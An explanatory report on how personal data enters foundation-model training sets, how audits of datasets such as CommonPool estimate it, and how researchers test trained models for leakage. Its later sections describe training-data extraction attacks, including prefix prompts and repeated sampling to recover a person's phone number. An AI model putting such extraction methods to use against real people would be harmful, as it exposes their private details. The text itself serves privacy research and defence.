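# Reducing personal data in foundation-model training sets: the methods and how well they work

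## How personal data enters training sets and what can go wrong

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions, writing code or generating pictures. Much of that data comes from the web, where software copies more pages than anyone could read. These pages include names, phone numbers, home addresses, faces and medical details. Data curation is the work of choosing, cleaning and packaging this material before training. Curators can reduce the personal data in it by leaving out whole sites, removing duplicates, masking details in text, rewriting records, obscuring faces and honouring requests for removal.

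A method for reducing personal data in training sets can be judged on whether it removes the data from the dataset and on whether a model trained on that dataset reveals less of it. The two results can differ. A model may never output a phone number that appears once in the dataset, and deleting a number from one document may not keep it from the model if there is a copy elsewhere.

### One résumé, from web page to model

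Suppose Marta Lind, a payroll accountant, puts her résumé on her personal website. It includes her name, email address, mobile number, home address, degree, employers and a portrait photo. Because the site is hers, she has more control over the data now than she ever will again. She can take the page down, put it behind a login, or add a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away. Many people lack that control. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), a technical and legal study of one large image dataset, distinguishes the person whom the data describes from the person who uploads it, and the person described may not know what the uploader has posted. If a former employer had put Marta's details on a staff page, she would have to find the page and then ask the employer to remove them.

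A crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows the links on them, reaches the site next. Some AI developers run their own crawlers or pay a contractor. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages about once a month and gives the archive away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. Developers trained at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 on filtered versions of its data, according to a Mozilla Foundation count cited on Common Crawl's *About* page. The same page describes the raw archive files as "immutable once written", so if Marta deletes her résumé in November, the October copy stays in the archive.

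Common Crawl could open that copy and read her phone number, but it has only about 18 staff. In practice, it chooses which sites to visit and doesn't read their contents. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, says in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the more freely a crawler follows links, the less its operator knows about whose data it has collected.

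Someone then has to extract usable content from the archive. The résumé's words go into a plain-text file, which Common Crawl supplies alongside the raw pages, and the portrait goes into datasets that pair images with captions. One such dataset, CommonPool, which Hong and colleagues studied, holds 12.8 billion pairs. Its curators took image links from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, along with each image's alt text, the short description that web authors attach for people who cannot see the picture. Marta's photo becomes a web address plus the words "Marta Lind, accountant". The curators can still trace both the résumé text and the photo to her site and look at what surrounded them.

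The next step, filtering, is a curator's best chance to remove or obscure personal data, by dropping Marta's site, masking her number or blurring her face. Whether this happens depends on what the filters are designed to catch. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) reports that the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl rely on simple techniques, which often target pornography or boilerplate such as menu text. Filters like these will probably let a tidy résumé through, because it is neither.

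Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated content, either before or after the filters run. If a recruitment site has copied Marta's résumé, a deduplication program may keep one version and discard the other, so her phone number appears in the training data once instead of twice. The curator sees a count of matches and has no reason to open either page.

Once the curator releases a dataset, everyone who downloads it controls their own copy. Each download of a text dataset containing Marta's résumé includes the full résumé. CommonPool's curators instead published a table of links and captions, and each user runs a script that fetches the images from the original sites. If Marta removes her portrait before a user runs the script, the link leads nowhere, but her name remains in the caption and anyone who fetched the photo earlier still has it. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, users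 had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets 2.2 million times. The platform that hosts the table can amend only its own copy. If a company keeps its training data private, Marta is worse off in one respect, because she cannot even search it for her name.

Before training a model, the developer can filter the data once more. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the documents better. Each document usually has only a slight effect on a very large set of weights, so there is no separate record that a person could ask someone to delete. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Sometimes a single document has a much larger effect. Memorisation means that a model has stored specific training examples well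 enough for someone to recover them. Leakage occurs when a model reveals personal data from its training set.

Once the model is in use, the company running it can block outputs that look like phone numbers and monitor what gets through. A person can type their own name into a chatbot, but a harmless answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised their phone number, because another prompt might produce it. Researchers test for memorisation by trying to extract training data, or by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the data before training and checking whether the model reproduces them.

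### What counts as personal data

The definition of personal data that best fits this subject is in Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes public information.

A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or passport number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. If Marta's name, photo and contact details are deleted from her résumé, it still describes a payroll accountant at the sugar refinery in a town of 6,000, with a degree from 2007. None of those facts identifies her alone, but together they would let any colleague recognize her. The EDPB similarly distinguishes data that identifies someone directly from information that can be linked to a person by means somebody is reasonably likely to use. Under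 that test, the stripped résumé is still personal data.

Direct identifiers are often easier to filter out during curation than indirect ones because many have a recognisable format. The EDPB's recommended measures include pattern-matching rules that catch details such as phone and social security numbers. These rules would miss an indirect identifier such as "payroll accountant at the sugar refinery", which has no set format.

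In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the legal definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

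Under the GDPR, Marta keeps her protection even though she published the résumé herself. The EDPB does not treat posting something openly, or the absence of a robots.txt file, as consent to scraping. Companies that scrape for AI training mostly rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their purpose against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. Marta's choice to post openly counts somewhat against her in that weighing, because people who make data visible to everyone can more readily expect others to process it. If she had used a platform that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training on its users' data, she could reasonably have expected her résumé not to be used this way.

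If Marta lived in Sacramento, the same page might fall outside the main privacy statute altogether. The California Consumer Privacy Act starts from a broad definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026) sets out: personal information includes anything that could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household. But the act exempts what is "publicly available". Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo for the state's privacy agency, lists three kinds of exempt information:

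- information lawfully available from government records;
- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, has lawfully made available to the general public;
- information from someone to whom the person disclosed it, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience.

CalPrivacy's *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026) lists court records and openly shared social media posts as examples of information that California's privacy law may not cover. The law still protects biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. It applies only to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, so a nonprofit or academic curator may not be covered at all, as Hong and colleagues point out.

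In 2018 the exemption covered only government records, and it lapsed if someone used them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Voters widened it in a 2020 ballot measure, and the current definition has no such purpose limit. Mahoney objects that the second category depends on what a business believes, even though whether a person made something public is a question of fact. On 13 August 2026, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held back a bill to remove the belief test and the third category, according to LegiScan's *CA SB435*. Another bill, SB 923, became law. It extends the right to delete beyond information a business collected from a person to include information it collected about them, according to a law firm's note, Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). This makes the right better suited to scraped data, but it still does not cover anything that counts as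 publicly available.

A curator who removed only the data that California law protects could therefore leave Marta's whole page in place. The EU definition is a stricter standard for cleaning methods.

### Three different harms

The simplest harm is exposure, which means that personal data is present in the dataset and readable. It can happen without a model, because someone can download the dataset and read it or search it for phone numbers. Exposure matters even when the pages were already public. A résumé that ten people a year come across on a personal site is obscure in practice, but it is much easier to find in a searchable collection of millions of pages. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 images in CommonPool show résumés. Curation reduces exposure directly. If the curator removes a person's phone number from every document, nobody can read it in that dataset, though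 it may remain on the live web and in the original archive.

The second harm is leakage, in which the model produces Marta's mobile number when a user asks about her or about something else entirely. Curation can reduce this risk, though less predictably. A model cannot memorise a number that was never in its training data, but it may memorise one from a single missed copy. Hong and colleagues also note that the presence of personal data in a training set does not guarantee that anyone can extract it from the model. A count of phone numbers in the dataset is therefore weak evidence about leakage, and assessing the risk requires testing the model itself.

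In the third case, the model states something about Marta that she never wrote down. Her résumé doesn't give her age, but her 2007 degree suggests it. A gap in 2016 followed by part-time work could lead the model to guess that she has children. Such guesses can do harm even when they are wrong. The best-known example of this kind of inference predates foundation models, when the retailer Target's analytics identified a teenager's pregnancy from ordinary purchases. The EDPB warns that AI models could likewise infer new facts about people by combining training data about them with data about others.

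Curation does little to stop a model from inferring facts about a person. Deleting Marta's page removes some clues about her, but the model has still learned from everyone else's records how careers and families tend to go, and a user can paste the remaining clues into the prompt. A model with a web search tool can read her live page without needing the training data. A curator could try to remove the general patterns as well, but this would greatly reduce utility, meaning how useful the data, or a model trained on it, remains after a privacy measure.

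### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most cleaning methods depend on a detector, a program that flags text or image regions likely to contain personal data. Recall and precision measure how well it works. Recall is the share of all personal data instances that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose a dataset has 1 billion documents and 10 million of them (1%) contain a phone number. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would find 9.5 million of these, but would also wrongly flag 9.9 million of the 990 million clean documents.

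| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a phone number | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| Clean | 9.9 million | 980.1 million | 990 million |
| Total | 19.4 million | 980.6 million | 1 billion |

Of the 19.4 million flagged documents, 9.5 million contain a phone number, so precision is about 49%. It is this low, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of clean documents, because clean documents outnumber the others 99 to 1. Precision would be lower still for rarer details. If only 0.1% of documents held a passport number, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%. To reach 95% precision on phone numbers without losing recall, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1% of clean documents to about 0.05%.

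The personal data in the 0.5 million missed documents stays in the training set, where a model can memorise it. The 9.9 million false alarms make the data less useful, because the curator deletes or alters harmless text, such as an order number or a line of a mathematical table. Tuning the detector to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

A high recall figure can also overstate how well any one person is protected. Marta's résumé holds four direct identifiers in its text. If the detector catches each with 95% probability, and its misses are independent, it catches all four only about 81% of the time, and one missed email address is enough to find her. The true total, 10 million in this example, is also unknown in a real dataset. Curators have to estimate recall from a sample that people have checked by hand, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of that sample.

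## Auditing a dataset for personal data

A dataset of billions of items is too large to read in full, so auditors estimate how much personal data it contains from a random sample. They run software that flags items in the sample likely to contain personal data, check the flagged items by hand, and scale the confirmed count up to the size of the whole dataset. The results are usually minimums, because the hand check removes false alarms but doesn't find items the software missed.

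### How far a sample reaches

Suppose an auditor randomly samples one item in every thousand and confirms 100 passports, which gives an estimate of 100,000 for the whole dataset. Another random sample would have held a slightly different number. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and for rare items it is about the square root of the confirmed count, here 10. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from about 80 to 120 passports in the sample, or 80,000 to 120,000 overall. If auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true total.

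The margin of error depends mostly on how many cases the auditor confirms, and hardly at all on what share of a huge dataset the sample covers. It is about ±20% with 100 confirmed cases and about ±60% with 10. An auditor who finds no passports in a sample of 12.8 million items can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 12.8 million. A dataset of 12.8 billion items could therefore still contain about 3,000 passports.

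A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the software misses half of all passports, or the reviewer mistakes specimen passports for real ones, the estimate will be wrong but the interval will be just as narrow.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues applied this method to CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, a random 0.1% sample (12.8 million pairs). They kept the default settings, as an ordinary user would. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked.

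Much of the personal data in an image dataset is text inside the pictures, so the team first needed optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract it. They tried four free OCR programs on 100 images that they had transcribed themselves. The best, PaddleOCR, recovered 68% of the words, and the next best recovered 47%. They then ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, over the captions and the recovered text, searched the same material for keywords, and inspected the hits.

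Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. It flagged government identity numbers in 4,100 captions and 2,800 images. Hong and colleagues found that many of the hits were false. Presidio had mistaken random strings of digits and letters for identity or account numbers, and the names included cartoon characters and historical figures. Multiplying the counts by a thousand would therefore estimate how much Presidio flags, not how much personal data there is. The researchers used the tool only to decide what to inspect, and counted only what they had seen themselves.

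#### Résumés

Checking eliminated most of the matches in the search for résumés. The team searched the OCR text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", and excluded images with filler text. This produced 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 had downloaded. After the team discarded those that were illegible, plainly fake or not résumés, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and matched 168 of the résumés to a public profile or news article that shared at least three details, such as a middle name, a job title and a graduation year.

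The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 confirmed résumés suggest about 168,000 overall. The paper reports a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000, and its headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end. The interval is wider than the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give because the researchers used a Bonferroni correction. When a study reports several intervals, this correction widens each one to keep the chance that any of them is wrong at 5% or less. For three estimates, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39. The square root of 168 is about 13, and 13 times 2.39 is about 31, so the full dataset's estimate is 168,000 plus or minus 31,000, close to the published range. Press reports of the audit used figures from an earlier version of the paper.

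The three-detail rule makes this a strict count. Scaling up all 805 genuine-looking résumés in the same way would give about 805,000, and some of the 637 that failed the test must belong to real people with a private profile or none. A keyword search of the captions found roughly 14,000 more candidates, too many to check. However, the estimate counts images, and the number of people is smaller because 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

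Most of the 168 résumés included contact details. A physical address appeared on 112, and 11 of those labelled it as a home address. Some listed religion, marital status, disability or a criminal record, and a few included a passport or driving licence number. Several also contained other people's personal data, such as a referee's phone number, a father's name or children's dates of birth. Only 27 came from SlideShare, a site where people post documents, while 107 came from Bing and Pinterest image servers, which often hold copies of images from other sites. A person's résumé might therefore well have reached CommonPool from a site they had never used.

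#### Identity documents and children

Hong and colleagues describe the identity documents they found in CommonPool but do not estimate a total. These include credit cards with the name and security code visible, US driving licences, social security numbers, passports from various countries, and birth certificates, mainly of celebrities. One social security number was on a military document, which the team traced to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had picked up a copy from an unrelated image host, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. To avoid adding to the exposure, the researchers altered the details in every example they published and checked that searching for the altered text did not lead back to the person.

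Children's data is harder to search for because it has no fixed format. The researchers first searched the captions for "child" and related words, which turned up the worst cases, among them a child's passport and a photo of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the full name and illness in the caption. They next tried websites that a commercial classifier labels safe for children, and found about 13,000 images, mostly of toys and cartoons. They then examined all 315 images from websites certified under the industry programmes that US children's privacy law provides for. A child's face appeared in 14 of these images, and a name in 14. The published interval of 272,000 to 358,000 estimates how many CommonPool images come from those certified websites, including images that contain no children's data. The 14 images showing a child's face would scale up to about 14,000, with a margin of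 about half either way.

#### Location data

A photo file can also contain Exif tags, hidden fields in which a camera records the time, the settings and sometimes the place. CommonPool's download tool saves these tags with the picture, and blurring faces or masking captions does not remove them. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag, but the tags were malformed after download, so Hong and colleagues extracted them again for 5,000 of the images. They recovered a precise latitude and longitude for 28.6% of these, and about 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name in the tags. If the 28.6% rate holds for all 102,000, about 29,000 images in the sample have exact coordinates, which would mean roughly 29 million in the full dataset.

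#### Missed faces

CommonPool includes the coordinates of every face that its curators' detector found, and the download tool blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. The researchers had evidence that the detector missed faces. Of the 142 image-text pairs they had collected that linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation, 139 had images showing faces, but only 119 had face coordinates.

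Running a detector again does not reveal what it missed, so Hong and colleagues checked the curators' face detector against a second one, Amazon's commercial Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. The curators' detector found at least one face in about 25,000 of them. Rekognition found faces in another 1,445, which the team inspected individually. Of these, 357 were drawings or cartoons and 234 had no face, leaving 854 images with real human faces that the curators' detector would not have blurred.

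Each image in this sample represents 128,000 in the dataset, so the estimate is 854 times 128,000, or about 109 million images. The standard error on 854 is 29, and 2.39 standard errors is about 70. This gives a range of 784 to 924 images in the sample, or 100 to 118 million in the dataset. The published interval is 100 to 119 million.

More than half of the images had faces that covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20), and few people could recognise a stranger from a face that small. The total of 109 million therefore overstates how many people a viewer could identify by face alone. But some of the missed faces were large and clear, and a viewer can identify even a small face when a name is printed beside it, as in a screenshot of a social media profile. Of the 854 images, 52 included a name, 155 a location, and 48 an obvious child under 13. If the share with names is the same across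 the dataset, about 6.7 million images include both an unblurred face and a name.

#### Why the totals are minimums

Every stage of the audit missed true cases. OCR missed about a third of the words, so a résumé in a poor scan might never have matched a keyword. The text searches were built around English. The face estimate includes only faces that Rekognition detected, and it leaves out about 1,500 images in which the curators' detector found some faces but Rekognition found more. The manual checks could also have counted false cases, such as convincing fakes, but the three-detail rule makes that unlikely for résumés.

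### Auditing text

Text is cheaper to search than images, so an auditor can run a simple detector over the whole dataset and save the sampling for the hand check. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, did this for ten mostly English datasets totalling more than 35 terabytes. They searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) using regular expressions, which are patterns for text of a given shape. For each dataset and type they then checked up to 100 matches by hand and multiplied the total by the share that were genuine. The correction made an enormous difference to the phone numbers:

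| Dataset | Raw matches | Genuine in hand check | Estimated phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en (web pages) | 6.16 billion | 66% | 4.07 billion |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 118 million | 91% | 107 million |
| C4 (web pages) | 21.4 million | 92% | 19.7 million |
| The Stack (computer code) | 505 million | 9% | 45 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 14.7 million | 7% | 1.0 million |

The Stack has four times as many raw phone number matches as OSCAR, but fewer than half as many after correction for false matches. Code contains many long numbers that can be mistaken for phone numbers. False matches elsewhere included property listings, product codes and a reading of a computer's memory use.

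The corrected figures are imprecise because they rest on small samples. In The Stack, 9 of the 100 matches checked were genuine, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, and the total from 21 to 83 million. For S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, Elazar and colleagues report 1.5 million phone numbers at 100% precision, but they had only one match to check.

They did not estimate recall. Their phone pattern matches ten digits grouped in the North American way, so it would miss many foreign numbers. They also counted every occurrence, so a number in the footer of a company's 5,000 web pages counts 5,000 times, and many of the numbers and addresses belong to organisations. The four billion phone numbers in mC4-en are therefore occurrences of strings that look like phone numbers and were judged to be real, and the number of people affected could be far lower.

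#### Sensitive details in Japanese

Illnesses and convictions are harder to count than phone numbers because they have no set format, and many legal systems give them stronger protection. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, looked for such information in Japanese web text from Common Crawl. Japan's privacy law has a category of information requiring special care, which includes an identifiable living person's medical history, disability, criminal record, race and creed.

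The team started with 2.61 million texts and kept the 1.06 million in which a program found a person's name. They then used two small language models, Gemma and Swallow, to screen those texts. Gemma flagged 72,262, but a hand check of 100 found only 11% correct. Swallow flagged 9,220, with 32% correct. Keeping only the 2,373 texts that both models flagged and on which Gemma reported high confidence raised precision to 55%. After a review by a much larger model, with people correcting its malformed answers, 1,216 texts remained. Medical history was the most common category, with 377, followed by disability, with 316.

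The final count of 1,216 sensitive texts is about one text in 2,100, but the true rate must be a good deal higher. If 11% of Gemma's 72,262 hits were correct, Gemma alone found about 7,900 sensitive texts, more than six times the final count. Minamoto and colleagues deliberately discarded most of them because they wanted clean examples for training a faster detector and didn't need a complete list. The final count was therefore not designed to measure how much sensitive data Japanese web text contains.

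The faster detector had the problem with rare cases described earlier. In cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training examples, the best version scored above 95% on both precision and recall. But one in ten of those examples was sensitive, a far higher share than on the web. When the team ran their models over the 1.06 million texts, every model's precision fell.

Combining all kinds of personal data into one count hides almost all detail about each kind. Minamoto and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which names made up 97.3% of Presidio's hits in C4 and 96.1% in the Pile, another large text dataset. A cleaning method that removed only names could cut either total by more than 95% and leave every medical history in place.

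#### Passwords and keys

An auditor can check login details by testing whether they work instead of reviewing them by hand. The security company Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl for passwords and API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services (Leon, 2025, *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*). The scan covered 2.67 billion pages from the December 2024 crawl and found 11,908 passwords and keys that still worked (Daily Security Review, *12,000 API Keys and Passwords Found in AI Training Datasets*). About 63% of them appeared on more than one page (SC Magazine UK, *Common Crawl LLM Training Dataset Exposes Thousands of API Keys, Passwords*), so removing a single page would often leave the password or key in the archive.

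This is the most precise of these audits, because a secret that opens an account is certainly genuine. But it leaves out every password that its owner had already changed, although anyone can still read those in the archive and may try them on the owner's other accounts. Many API keys belong to companies and are not personal data. The title of Leon's report also implies more than the scan showed, since the scan covered only Common Crawl. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains models on data from that archive, but outsiders cannot see which pages it kept or what it removed from them.

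### From the dataset to the model

Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because developers often keep their training data secret. Developers who did use it may have trained on different data, because the blurring can be switched off and later downloads would lack data from thousands of websites that had closed.

Even when a model was trained on exactly the dataset that was audited, the counts do not predict how much personal data the model will leak. Google trained T5 on C4 and a later model, umT5, on mC4. Elazar and colleagues estimate that the English part of mC4 contains about 200 times as many phone numbers as C4, but this does not mean that umT5 will reveal 200 times as many, or even that it will reveal more than T5. They make no claim about how risky the data they counted is.

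Marta also cannot use a sample to determine whether she is affected. If CommonPool contains one image of her résumé, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was in the 0.1% that Hong and colleagues downloaded. She would have to search the full dataset to find out whether it is there.

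## Testing whether a trained model leaks personal data

To find out what a model has memorised, testers try to extract training data from it, plant canaries (invented secrets) in the training data and look for them afterwards, or use the model's behaviour to infer whether it trained on a particular document. A correct answer does not by itself prove a leak, because a model can guess an email address correctly, and cleaning the dataset would not have prevented the guess.

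### Extraction

The usual extraction test requires access to the model and a copy of its training data. The tester picks a training document, gives the model the beginning and checks whether it continues the text correctly. For Marta's résumé, the prompt would be everything up to "Mobile:", and the tester would count a leak if her exact number came next. In a common version of the test, the tester supplies 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and checks whether the model's next 50 match the document exactly.

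Few real attackers have the text right before Marta's number but not the number itself, since that usually requires a redacted copy. A stranger is more likely to know only her name, or to want any working phone number. Testers imitate these attackers with prompts such as "Marta Lind's mobile number is" or "Please list some phone numbers", and compare the answers with the training data.

How much personal data a test recovers depends heavily on how much information the tester puts in the prompt. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted short invented biographies into a model's training data, then tried to recover single details, such as a person's university. When they supplied the rest of the biography and a list of possible answers, the model chose correctly almost every time for biographies that had appeared 16 times in the training data. When they supplied only the name,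 accuracy fell sharply. An extraction rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports what the prompts contained.

#### Many attempts

Chatbots normally choose each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce Marta's number once and then not again. If the chance of producing it is p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

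1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. A tester who prompts the model once could easily miss a number that a patient attacker would get.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the probability that it outputs a particular string by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, without making thousands of attempts. If a phone number takes five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 25%, the probability of outputting the whole number is 0.25^5, or about 0.001.

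Many tests remove randomness by making the model choose its most probable token at every step, so each prompt has one fixed answer. These tests miss some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the preceding text, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation, but the test missed the passage because the model's fixed answer differed slightly from the original.

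A near-verbatim test would have counted that answer, because it accepts any output within a set number of edits of the original. In the *Gatsby* example, adding two near matches raises the chance to at least 35.8%. The researchers could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia sequences near-verbatim from the model OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% exactly. Near-verbatim matching is the more realistic measure for prose, such as a description of someone's illness, but it suits phone numbers badly because changing one digit gives somebody else's number. For phone numbers, a tester would do better to ignore only differences in spaces, punctuation and country codes.

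### Telling memory from guesswork

A capable model can complete some passages that were not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked its most probable continuation.

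| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training text | Exact matches, later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-alarm rate was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate with ten-token continuations, but there were almost no false alarms with 50 tokens. Phone numbers and email addresses are short, so tests for them could also produce false alarms, although an arbitrary number is much harder to guess than the end of an encyclopaedia sentence.

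Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule for deciding when a text counts as memorised. The tester computes a score, such as p, for the training text and for N controls, which are similar texts the model has never seen. The tester then counts the controls that score at least as high as the training text, adds one, and divides by N + 1. If the tester claims memorisation only when the result is 0.01 or less, the chance of wrongly flagging an unseen text is at most 1%. With 5,000 controls, the lowest error rate the tester can guarantee is 1 in 5,001. The guarantee depends on the controls being new to the model and similar to the training text in source, format and length.

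The same comparison exposes prompts that supply the answer. A model given a training passage and asked to repeat it will succeed, but it will repeat an unseen passage just as well. In a less obvious case, Cooper and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that would make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The search found one, but it also found a prompt that produced a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

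#### Cues in the prompt

Email addresses are especially easy to guess because many combine a person's name with a common provider. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much apparent leakage comes from clues like these. They studied three multilingual models, trained on the web dataset mC4, in 32 languages. For each prompt they computed a cue score, the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the correct answer, divided by the length of the answer. If the prompt includes a fax number that differs from the correct ten-digit phone number only in the last digit, the cue score is 0.9.

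Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When the team kept only prompts with a cue score below 0.5, almost no successes remained in any language. Strong cues also worked on documents outside the training data, which is good evidence that the models inferred the details from the cues. Given only a name, the models recovered at most 0.06% of email addresses. About 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, and they closely matched the person's name.

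Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Their evidence is strong for details that follow a pattern, but a high cue score shows only that the model could have guessed the answer. If the model had also memorised the address, the method would discard a real leak. The models tested are small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion parameters (weights). The team also asked for phone numbers without naming anyone, and counted 2,074 of the numbers the largest model produced, or 0.28%, as real. An attacker would struggle to pick these out from the rest. Without a comparison model that had never seen the data, nobody can tell how many of the 2,074 were correct by chance.

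*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found far more leakage in a different model, Pythia-6.9B, which is open and was trained on the Pile dataset. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, each containing a real email address or phone number, gave the model the text before that detail, and collected 32 answers each time. An exact match counted as a leak only if the model did not also produce the same detail after text from an unrelated document. The model leaked 83 of the 500 details (16.6%), made up of 64 of the 300 email addresses and 19 of the 200 phone numbers. The rate was 35.8% in code, markup and configuration files and 12.1% in prose.

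Maricato's control rules out details that the model produces in any context, such as an address printed in thousands of files. It does not rule out guesses based on the original text, because swapping that text also removes the person's name. Some of the 64 email addresses may therefore be guesses of the kind Luo and colleagues describe. The phone numbers are harder to explain as guesses, unless a similar number appeared nearby. The two studies also differed in training data and languages, and Maricato made 32 attempts per document while Luo and colleagues checked a single fixed answer. A test that combined Maricato's repeated attempts with a cue score would show how much of the gap between the two studies' results is due to guessing.

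#### A model trained without the data

The most convincing control is a second model trained the same way but without the personal data in question. Anything the second model gets right about that data is a guess, and any extra success by the first model is due to the data. Wei and colleagues built their Hubble models in such pairs, one with the invented biographies and one without. They also randomly held some biographies out of both models, so they could compare people in the training data with similar people who were not. This control comes closest to measuring how much less a model would leak if a curator had removed the data. However, it takes a lot of computing. The project used 200,000 hours of GPU time for models of at most 8 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model at all.

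The control takes much less computing for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The model from before fine-tuning can serve as the comparison if its training set did not already include the new data. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations to which they had added invented personal details. When they compared models or types of attacker, they subtracted the original model's success rate from the fine-tuned model's. They excluded New York and Los Angeles from the test of home cities because the original model predicted those two for nearly everyone.

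*TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation during fine-tuning, points out that most memorisation scores measure how much more probability a model gives to a sensitive detail than a reference model does, so the choice of reference determines what counts as memorised. A weak reference would make details seem memorised when the model could predict them from its general ability.

If there is no second model, testers can compare the same model's results on documents inside and outside its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), a model fine-tuned on Enron emails recovered 2% to 6% of the email addresses in its training messages, depending on the method, but at most 0.12% of those in Enron messages it had not seen. Since both sets came from the same source, cues and naming habits should have helped about equally with each, so the model had probably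 memorised most of the addresses it recovered.

### Canaries

A developer can make lucky guesses very unlikely by inventing the secret. The developer writes a canary, such as "Marta Lind's door code is 7314", inserts it into the training data a known number of times and trains the model. Afterwards the developer computes the probability that the model gives to 7314 and to every other four-digit code after the same words, and ranks the codes from most to least probable. The canary exposure score is

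log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the planted secret)

There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and log2 of 10,000 is about 13.3. If 7314 ranks first, the score is 13.3, the maximum. If it ranks tenth, the score is 13.3 − 3.3 = 10, and if it ranks 5,000th, 1. Each extra point halves the rank. A model that had learned nothing about the code would rank it at random, so the code would score 10 or higher only about once in a thousand tries.

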